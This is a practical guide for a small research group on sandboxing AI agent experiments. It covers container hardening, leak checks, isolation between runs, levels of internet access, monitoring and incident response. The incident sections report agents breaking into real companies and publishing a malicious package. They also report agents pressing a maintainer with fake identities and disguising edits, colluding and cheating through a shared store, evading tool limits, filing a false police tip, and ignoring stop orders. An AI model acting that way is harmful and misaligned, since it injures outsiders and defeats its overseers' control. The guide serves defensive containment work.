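AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) reports that capable models can reliably exploit common errors of this kind when prompted to.

People usually enable these settings to fix another problem. For example, when a build fails inside the container, someone on a forum may suggest privileged mode, and the setting then stays in the file for years. Products can also come with these settings enabled. The installed version of Daytona hard-coded privileged mode, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this blocked four of the seven further protections they tried to add.

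Inspect does not let a Docker sandbox write to a folder on the host unless the researcher marks that folder as unsafe because, according to AISI, an agent could use even one such folder to change the settings of a later run. The check covers only folders, so Inspect will still start a container in privileged mode or with access to the Docker socket. A researcher's own configuration file replaces Inspect's automatic one, including the line that turns off the network.

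*Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists settings that strengthen a container: a non-administrator user, a read-only system folder, no extra capabilities, a fixed software image, and limits on processor and memory use. METR leaves the first two out of its strict level because most tasks would stop working. AISI adds that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container anyway. A small group should therefore start by removing extra capabilities and limiting processor and memory use, which break fewer tasks. If METR's Hawk can't apply one of the strict controls, it stops the evaluation with an error that names the setting. A small group's scripts could do the same instead of quietly falling back to a weaker sandbox.

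Research code can bypass a well-configured container. Even with Docker selected as the sandbox in Inspect, a tool's own code runs on the host machine, and only the commands it explicitly sends to the container run inside it. For example, if a calculator tool passes a formula from the model to Python without sending that step to the sandbox, Python evaluates the formula on the researcher's laptop, which also holds their email.

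### What an agent can find out from inside

A sandbox can hold and still reveal a good deal about the people who built it. In a 2026 test, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox on its research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the agent could reach nothing outside except internal servers that passed its requests on to language models. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* lists what it found:

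| What the agent worked out | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| That it belonged to AISI | Domain names in the network settings and security certificates |
| A staff member's full name | A username in the container's network settings |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings |
| How AISI routes and authenticates calls to models | The agent's own configuration files |
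| A timeline of AISI's research themes | A list of over a thousand fine-tuned models, which one request returned |

AISI tried to remove the traces after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. An intermediate server with dummy keys and addresses was meant to hide AISI's identity, but it didn't work because the agent could connect to outside services directly.

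AISI warns that an agent that uses outside websites could pass the details on, either through its own reasoning or because a malicious page told it to. It also warns that an agent that recognises an evaluation may behave differently, which would make the measurement unreliable. The test is weak evidence of how often agents look for such details unprompted, since AISI asked this one to. But an agent reads the same configuration files when it is just debugging a failed connection.

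The choice of sandbox removes some of these traces. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for details of the host, such as its memory size and disk serial numbers. The container product revealed 10 of them and gVisor 2. Two microVM products revealed none and a third revealed the processor's model name, because of a default setting. No sandbox will remove a name that the researchers themselves put inside, so the rest is housekeeping:

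- Use neutral names, such as "runner" and "task-12", for accounts, machines, folders and cloud projects.
- Build the software image from a clean folder, without the researcher's shell history, code-repository history or personal settings.
- Let the experiment's key see only the model it needs, so that it can't list the others.
- Give fine-tuned models codenames, because a name like "sabotage-v3" gives away the research plan.

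*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to the task itself. It replaces the private task identifier with a random alias, because agents could look up the public game names used in earlier versions. An agent can still recognise a well-known puzzle by its contents.

A group can repeat AISI's test in an hour by putting an ordinary agent in the finished sandbox, asking it who runs the sandbox, and fixing any leaks it finds. The group should hide only names, addresses and plans. AISI notes that an agent can infer from an unnaturally empty environment that it is in a test, so hiding everything may make the experiment less realistic.

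### Keeping one run out of the next

OpenAI, a large laboratory, trained and tested research models in the first half of 2026 in sandboxes that mostly had no internet access. It intended most of the agents to work alone. The sandboxes had access to a shared package store so that agents could install software, but the agents found that they could also leave files there. On 12 May, one left a note asking others for a missing file. Agents came to use the store as a message board, and flaws in it later gave agents a way to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI had rebuilt the store that month, which erased the messages, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages.

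The message board also made the evaluation's results unreliable. The evaluation consisted of 898 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a target to find hidden data. They included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that set. Most of the agents involved got the correct answer by cheating. A correct answer from one of these runs was therefore poor evidence of hacking skill, and it might not have been one agent's work.

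Breaking into Hugging Face took a very capable model and an enormous amount of computing, although OpenAI expects other models, including openly available ones, to become comparable soon. Leaving the first note required neither that capability nor that much computing. In a small group, the equivalent of OpenAI's package store might be a network drive, a results database or a code repository that every run can write to. It is safest to install everything the task needs in the image beforehand, so that the run doesn't need a store. If runs must share data, they should have read-only access to it.

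Leftovers from earlier runs can distort results even when no agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task, and a group runs it 20 times in the same folder. The first success leaves a working solution there, and every later agent finds it. Run *k* then fails only if the first *k* attempts would all have failed unaided, which has probability 0.9 to the power *k*. The expected number of successes is therefore about 12, so the group would report a success rate of about 60% for an agent whose real rate is 10%. More runs would make the error worse. Leftovers can also lower the measured rate, for example when one run fills the disk.

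A fresh environment for each attempt prevents this. Inspect gives each sample its own sandbox and removes it when the task finishes, unless someone interrupts the clean-up. METR's platform also creates a new disk and network policy for every attempt. State can also survive outside the container, in an agent program's saved history or the account it uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* clears that state before every run, keeping only the login and a few settings. In an earlier version of its set-up, an agent had apparently used a second copy of the game program on the same machine.

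Software versions need to stay fixed throughout an experiment. If Monday's runs and Thursday's runs use different libraries, a change in the score may come from the environment rather than the agent, which *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls environment drift. Docker images usually have a readable tag, such as a Python version, but the publisher can move that tag to a newer image. AISI recommends naming the image by its digest, a long code that identifies its exact contents. The group then gets no security fixes inside the image until it changes the digest. This is acceptable for a few weeks if the group keeps updating the host and Docker, whose flaws matter more for containment.

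Answers and graders belong outside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system whose agents have administrator rights in a gVisor sandbox and can alter almost any file there, so the system treats everything inside as untrusted. Reference answers stay on another server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when an agent submits its work. A checking program inside the sandbox doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could have replaced the tools the program relies on. Grading on the server that holds the answers is also risky, because it puts the agent's code on the same machine as the answers. A small group can copy the submitted files into a fresh container and run the tests there.

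*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, the claim that a model solves a task alone needs a fair grader and separate runs. If the runs shared a folder, even a thousand of them would not be enough to support the claim.

### One agent experiment on a small budget

Suppose the six-person group wants to know whether a public model, given a hard programming task, will alter the tests instead of fixing the program. The agent gets four attempts at each of 50 tasks. It needs a command line and a text editor, but no internet or GPU. The model may well alter the tests, but it has its normal safeguards and the task gives it no reason to attack the machine, so a container with gVisor is enough.

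The group rents an eight-processor Linux server, typically for less than a dollar an hour, and puts only this experiment on it. The engineer installs the security updates, Docker, gVisor and Inspect. Inspect runs on the server but outside the containers, using a key that has a low spending limit and stays out of the sandbox. By default, Inspect runs up to two Docker sandboxes per processor, so up to 16 at a time. If each attempt takes 20 minutes, all 200 finish in about four and a half hours.

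The engineer then builds an image containing the tasks' software and refers to it by digest. A short configuration file selects gVisor, turns the network off and limits each container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. Inspect copies the task files in, so the containers don't need to mount a folder from the host. After each attempt, a script copies out the program and the agent's version of the tests. It runs the original tests in a second container, under the same limits, and compares the agent's version with the originals. If the software won't run under gVisor, an ordinary container is a tolerable fallback because the server holds so little.

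Nobody should assume that the file does what it appears to do. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends pairing each limit with evidence that it works. For this experiment the checks take perhaps half an hour, and the engineer runs them through the same tools that the agent will use:

| Limit | Test | Result if the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools run in the container | Have every tool print the name of its machine | The container's name, never the server's |
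| Host files are out of reach | Put a marker file in the server's home folder and search for it | Not found |
| gVisor is in use | Print the kernel version | A version ending in "gvisor" |
| The network is off | Fetch a public web page, then contact the server itself | Both fail |
| Memory is limited | Ask for one gigabyte | The program stops and the other containers carry on |
| Runs are separate | Write a file in one attempt and look for it in the next | Not found |
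| Names are gone | Search files and settings for the group's and the staff's names | Nothing |
| Clean-up works | List the containers after the run | None left |

The engineer should also try the file search and the web request on the server itself, where both ought to succeed. Otherwise a test that failed because of a misspelt file name or web address would look like a working limit. METR warns that finding sensitive-looking parts of a kernel inside gVisor doesn't mean the agent has reached the host, because gVisor imitates some parts that an ordinary container would hide.

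The group then runs two or three samples and reads the logs before starting all 200. It repeats the checks whenever somebody edits the configuration, because a one-line change can replace a default. When the experiment ends, the group copies the logs elsewhere and deletes the server.

These checks catch ordinary mistakes, but not flaws that nobody knows about yet, such as the ones OpenAI's agents found in the package store. If the group later borrows a model without safeguards and gives it hacking tasks, the group should put the containers inside a virtual machine on a server of its own, or ask the lender to host the run.

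## Deciding whether an experiment may reach the internet

The programming test could run with its network off because the engineer had put everything the agent needed into the image. That isn't always possible, because an agent may have to install a library nobody anticipated, read this week's news, or look for hacking tools as a real attacker would. In 2026 several organisations with far more staff than a small group ran tests in which agents could reach the internet, sometimes without realising the agents had access. Some of the agents attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

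### Four levels of access

| Access | What a group can measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coding, reasoning, hacking inside a simulated network, most kinds of misbehaviour | Tasks fail because a package is missing |
| The model's API only | The same, with agent programs that have to run inside the sandbox | The agent runs up a bill, or searches the web through the provider |
| An allowlist, through a proxy | Tasks that need packages, documentation or a few known sites | The agent uploads something to a permitted site |
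| Open, with live monitoring | How an agent behaves among real sites and strangers | The agent harms somebody before the monitor stops it |

The second level is for agent programs that call the model from inside the sandbox, as many coding agents do. Inspect calls the model from outside, so most Inspect experiments can stay at the first level. For experiments that need the second level, the group runs a small relay program outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to the relay, which adds the API key and forwards the request to the provider, so the key never enters the sandbox. Some providers also let a model search the web from the provider's own servers. The relay must block requests that turn on web search, because it would give the agent internet access.

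A proxy is a server that makes connections on behalf of other machines. At the third level, it is the sandbox's only route to the internet and enforces the allowlist whatever tools the agent has. This is useful because agents sometimes work around a tool's limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A short link won't get past a proxy that also checks the site it leads to.

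Most allowlists restrict which sites an agent can contact but not what it can do there. A programmer's list would probably begin with GitHub, where people share code, and PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Agents misused both in the cases below. Web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can detect which site an agent contacts but not whether the agent is downloading or uploading. A group that needs only packages can set up a server that holds copies of them and gives the sandbox read-only access. That server needs security updates promptly, because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in a similar package server.

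At the fourth level nothing limits where the agent goes, and safety depends on how quickly somebody or something can stop it.

### Access that nobody intended

Irregular, an Israeli startup, builds simulated networks in which AI companies test how well their models can hack. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

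All six runs used Irregular's environments. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed.

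In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

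Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, found setup instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It tried several ways to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account, then wrote a malicious package under the missing package's name and published it on PyPI. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. Claude stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

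In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others, broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic later replayed the run from various points, and the model usually carried on with the attack, so the stop may have been luck.

None of this took unusual skill. The models exploited weak passwords and pages with no login, and they had no sandbox to escape because the internet connection was already open. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

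A fourth incident took longer to find. Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting files for METR's independent review. In September, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before anyone found out. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

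OpenAI and Meta were affected as well as Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for running the site. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, attributes all three companies' cases to a misconfigured test environment.

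### How Irregular and its customers differ

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models before a release. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known domain. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run, and that this made them hard to detect.

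Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. Anthropic's version also fits the details better, since the name clash played no part in the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Closing the network would have prevented all of the incidents, while a different company name would have prevented only the first.

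The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says it gave the models the target's internal addresses and never told them to attack anything outside. Anthropic says none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Both could be true, because an agent can be told where its target is without being told to leave other systems alone.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had been reckless and that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Irregular saw nothing notable in any model's behaviour, arguing that the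 site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. The weak security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real company.

The low rates offer little reassurance. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but the total includes many runs of other tests, and four of the six came from one evaluation. A group using that evaluation would have faced a much higher risk.

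### Access that was deliberate

In AISI's incident a few days later, the agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately allowed it, not because a network was misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that the agents could download tools and show what they could do under conditions like a human attacker's. Until then, this setup had been standard in its tests of hacking ability.

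In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or services without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people install. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding in several cases.

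The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, which the agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff looked at the transcript within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. However, the alert depended on the agent using an unusual route. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

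AISI gives several causes for the agents' misbehaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. However, agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to avoid, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do with the internet. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

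Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, but these were hacking tasks and most of the trouble came from one model with its filters off, so the rate certainly doesn't apply to every experiment. Still, a small group that borrows a model without safeguards for this kind of task can't assume that it is safe because it does few runs. At the same rate, a group that did 20 runs would have an 82% chance of at least one such episode (1 minus 0.918 to the power 20).

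### Would the agent have stopped if it had known?

AISI replayed the attack in simulation to test whether the agents were confused and whether clearer information would have stopped them. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of a transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was live. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its actions.

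The attack rate didn't change, and Mythos 5 continued in every sample even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the other six models showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

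Ordering the model not to attack worked better than giving it information. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section with this order to the summary, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. Like other written rules, the order lowered the rate without bringing it to zero. It might have worked better in the original prompt, where such orders usually go.

Anthropic ran similar replays of its own incidents, with somewhat different results. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, but unambiguous evidence made it stop. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two investigations used different transcripts and edits, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

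Newer models do better in these simulations, but it's hard to know how much that means. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, perhaps partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. The later models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

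### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Those were all hacking tests, which most small groups don't run. Anthropic's October findings are closer to what such groups do. They come from evaluations and everyday internal use, and fall into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting data that required a fee or an access token, and the trick with shortened links. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

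Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small public model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

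The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

This is probably the most useful case for a small group because its circumstances were ordinary. The model was weak by 2026 standards, the task was harmless, and someone had written a list of forbidden actions. The list had a gap, as such lists tend to when an agent can land on any page on the web. A proxy that let the agent load pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip without anyone having to anticipate that the agent might contact a police department.

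### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular argues that some experiments need internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them, and a company might then release a dangerous model with too little protection. AISI had the same reason for open access. The argument has some force, because a test that makes a dangerous model look safe can do more harm than one run that goes wrong. Anthropic also learned from the incidents. It says that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going out of bounds.

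But much of the realism sought in these tests didn't require open access. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and a read-only package server or an allowlist could have supplied most of them. OpenAI notes that its model didn't need to take unsanctioned actions to complete the task. Open access also damaged the measurement because, as with OpenAI's message board, the runs were no longer separate attempts. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

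The large organisations have moved away from live internet access. AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, once it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from the same month, describes offline environments for both training and evaluation. OpenAI has every reason to want realistic tests, so this is a strong sign that offline ones are good enough for most purposes.

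The best remaining case for live access is that models increasingly recognise simulations and may behave well only for that reason. But a small group is badly placed to solve this by letting agents contact strangers, because it has no security team to notice odd traffic and the strangers haven't agreed to take part. It can make its tests more realistic by running its own website on the public internet, having volunteers answer the email addresses, and allowing the agent to reach only that site and those volunteers. Saved copies of real pages are usually enough for studying how agents read the web, and they are the same on every run.

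### Before the run

Suppose the six-person group wants to know whether an agent that researches a question online admits when it can't find a source. The researcher would like open access. The group's rule should be that the network is off unless someone writes down why it has to be on, which takes one paragraph:

- what the experiment couldn't measure without access
- which sites the agent needs, and whether it has to send them anything
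- who approved the access (someone with no stake in the results), and when it ends.

Writing the paragraph may well be enough to decide the question. In this case, the researcher would probably notice that the agent needs only a search function and a few thousand pages, which the group can save in advance. If the agent does need live pages, the group gives it a proxy that allows only listed sites and blocks form submissions.

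The engineer then applies the rule outside the sandbox, in the cloud provider's firewall or on the host, where an agent with administrator rights in its container can't change it. Next comes a test from inside, more thorough than the one for the programming experiment. Irregular's customers believed for months that their models were offline, and one attempt to load a public web page from the right container would have shown otherwise. A short script can try each of the following and refuse to start the experiment if any succeeds:

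| Request from inside the sandbox | Why it needs its own test |
|---|---|
| A public web page that isn't on the allowlist | This is the ordinary way out |
| A public server, by its numeric address | Blocking name lookups alone leaves this open |
| A lookup of a public domain name | Lookups can carry data out even if web pages don't load |
| The same requests over IPv6 | Firewall rules sometimes cover only the older type of address |
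| The cloud provider's metadata service | It may give the machine's own credentials to any program that asks |
| An upload to the package server | The agent should only be able to read from it |

The script has to run before every batch, because somebody may have opened the network for another experiment in the meantime. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks for the same frequency from organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. This escape test is sensible before a hacking experiment but excessive before a test of web research.

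**Fictional names** also need a check. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run, since people register new domains all the time. A simpler solution is to use a name ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own one. If that looks too artificial, the group can buy a realistic domain for a few dollars a year and leave it empty. The check should cover every name an agent might look up, including software packages, usernames and email addresses. Mythos 5 took advantage of a package name that nobody had registered, so a search for existing companies would not have helped.

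The prompt should state the scope as an order. Anthropic now advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may turn out to be false, and an agent that finds a working connection can then conclude that the connection must be part of the simulation. The order applies whether or not the firewall works. For a hacking task, the group might write: "Attack only the three machines listed here. Do not contact any other system, create accounts, publish anything or message anyone. If you cannot reach a target, stop and report it."

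The last sentence of that prompt may matter most. Opus 4.7 and the research model both looked elsewhere after failing to reach their simulated targets. The early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent should have a tool that ends the run, and the scoring shouldn't treat an honest report of a broken task as a failure.

For the same reason, the engineer should confirm that **the task is solvable** by running a known solution in the finished environment, with the same tools and network rules. An earlier successful run on a laptop is not enough. If a question-answering test deliberately includes questions with no answer, as this group's experiment does, the prompt must allow "no source found" as a result.

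### While it runs

In a closed exercise, the simulated machines have private addresses that the group chose, so a connection to any public address is out of bounds, whatever the agent's reason for making it. A firewall can check every connection for this without AI. Irregular says that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and most detectors flag the legitimate ones. That is true of a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour in general, but checking where traffic is going is much simpler.

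A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its three original incidents. Those that watch live and block actions caught the behaviour reliably. Those that review the reasoning afterwards missed it in Mythos 5 because they, like the model, concluded that everything was simulated. Such monitors are still useful for detecting misconduct inside the permitted area, which a firewall can't detect, but they should assess the agent's actions separately from its justifications.

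A small group can use a script that reads the firewall's log and pauses the sandbox after a refused connection. Agents routinely try to install packages, so the script can ignore refused requests to PyPI and respond to all others. It should send a message to someone's phone, because a chat channel may go unread on weekends.

An experiment with open internet access also needs a person to supervise it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says the trouble usually came late. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for that long. A group that insists on open access should therefore run one agent at a time, during working hours, with a time limit of an hour or two, and require approval for anything the agent sends. An experiment that can't work under those conditions is too large for the group.

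The plan should name the person on duty and a deputy. Either can stop everything without asking the researcher or the director, or being sure that something is wrong. They need a single command that cuts the network and pauses all runs, and they should try it once before the experiment starts. AISI took about an hour with a security team on hand, and a group that has to find out who knows the cloud password will take longer.

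### If an agent gets out

After an incident, the group should first cut the connection and keep the server's disk, the firewall log and the full transcripts as evidence, rather than delete the server as in the previous experiment. It should then search its earlier runs for the same problem. Searching for public addresses is a good start. The search should include runs that everybody believes were offline, because those were the ones Anthropic's first review missed.

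The group should keep a contact list that starts with the company that lent the model and the cloud provider. Platforms such as GitHub can remove what an agent left behind and help reach the users it dealt with, as they did for AISI. Affected people or companies may have no other way of learning about the incident, so the group should tell them quickly and plainly what the agent did, when, from which addresses, and what it may have copied.

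Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations four days after it began its review, and three days later it was still trying to reach one of them. Strangers may be even less likely to believe such a message from a small group, so it helps if a named person sends it from an address the recipient can check on the group's website. According to The Record, the Irregular break-ins may also raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Six researchers are unlikely to know the answers, and some data protection deadlines are only days long, so the list should also include a lawyer who has agreed in advance to take the call.

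## Keeping production machines separate from research work

An agent that cannot contact anyone outside the group may still be able to reach the group's own website, database or email. Small groups are especially exposed because the same few people run the experiments and maintain everything else, often on the same few machines.

### What counts as production

A small group can easily have more production systems than it realises, because many of them began as experiments. For example, a transcript viewer that a researcher wrote in an afternoon becomes a production system once a funder has the link.

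| Item | Why it counts | How research work gets near it |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Readers and funders rely on it | Someone publishes from the laptop that runs agents |
| Transcript viewer | Outsiders can query it | It reads the same database as the experiments |
| Results database | Repeating old runs is expensive, and impossible once a provider retires the model | Every run writes to it |
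| Backups | They may be the last copy | The everyday cloud login can delete them |
| Shared cluster | Colleagues or other organisations have jobs on it | Jobs share disks and a network |
| Staff laptops | They hold logins to everything else | Coding agents run on them |
| Email | Whoever controls it can reset most other passwords | Someone asks an agent to sort it |

Production and research are harder to keep separate when one person runs everything from one machine. If a researcher's laptop publishes the website, stores the cloud login and runs a coding agent, the agent normally starts with all of that researcher's permissions. The computer treats a command that updates the website the same as one that tidies up an experiment, because both come from the same user. Alpert (2025) notes that separate user accounts form a security boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under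 one. Alpert adds that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank and the cloud credentials.

### An agent with a key and administrator rights

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In 2024 he wanted to connect from his laptop to his desktop but didn't know the desktop's address on his network, so he asked an agent he had written to find the machine and log in. The agent was a few hundred lines of Python that ran Claude's commands on the laptop and sent the output back to Claude.

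The agent tried several network tools and found the desktop. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which quotes a report in The Register, says that an SSH key let the agent in without a password and that the account it used had administrator rights. Shlegeris had expected the agent to stop there, but he had walked away and forgotten about it. When he came back ten minutes later, it had upgraded a lot of software, including the Linux kernel, and edited the boot settings. Shlegeris admits in his post, which appears in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, that he was "amused enough to just let it continue", and the desktop ended up unable to boot.

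His instructions may have encouraged this. A Slashdot commenter quoted them as telling the agent that it didn't need to ask before installing software and should continue without help where it could. The desktop's login message also showed that 227 updates were available. If the quotations are accurate, the agent interpreted its instructions too broadly rather than defying them, and a more careful prompt might have saved the desktop.

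An account without administrator rights would have been a more reliable protection. It would have been enough for the task, which was only to find a computer and log in, and the agent could not have used it to replace the kernel. Putting the desktop on a separate network would not have helped, since Shlegeris wanted the agent to reach it.

### From a test inbox to a real one

In February 2026, an agent setup failed Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. It was OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AISI also used in its sandbox test, running on a Mac mini with access to email. A group of three could easily have the same setup.

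Yue had tried the agent for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. She then gave it her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic summarising of a long transcript, and the instruction to wait got lost.

In a screenshot Willison describes, Yue then asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, and had told it to stop twice more by 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note about trashing all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

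It isn't clear how much mail Yue lost. She wrote that the agent was "speedrun deleting" her inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. The commands were for Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably recover most of them.

Yue was right to start with a test inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later called the move to the real one a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success on it could not have revealed the fault. A test copy should be about as large and messy as the original.

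The agent also had more permission than it needed. Gmail offers read-only access, which would have let the agent suggest deletions but not make them. The Mac mini was a separate machine, but it gave no protection because it had access to the real account.

### A public page with a route to private data

METR's transcript viewer lets outsiders read what agents did in its evaluations. In the spring of 2026, the viewer also accidentally exposed a way to query its database. The queries were read-only and covered only public data by default, but a bug could give access to unpublished evaluation data. METR had also misfiled some output from non-public models in this database.

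The hackers who probed METR that May tried this query route in passing. METR took the route down in its general shutdown of public services, but put it back up a few days later, still unaware of the bug. METR learned of the bug only when an independent security researcher reported it. It then took the route offline again and paid the researcher a bounty.

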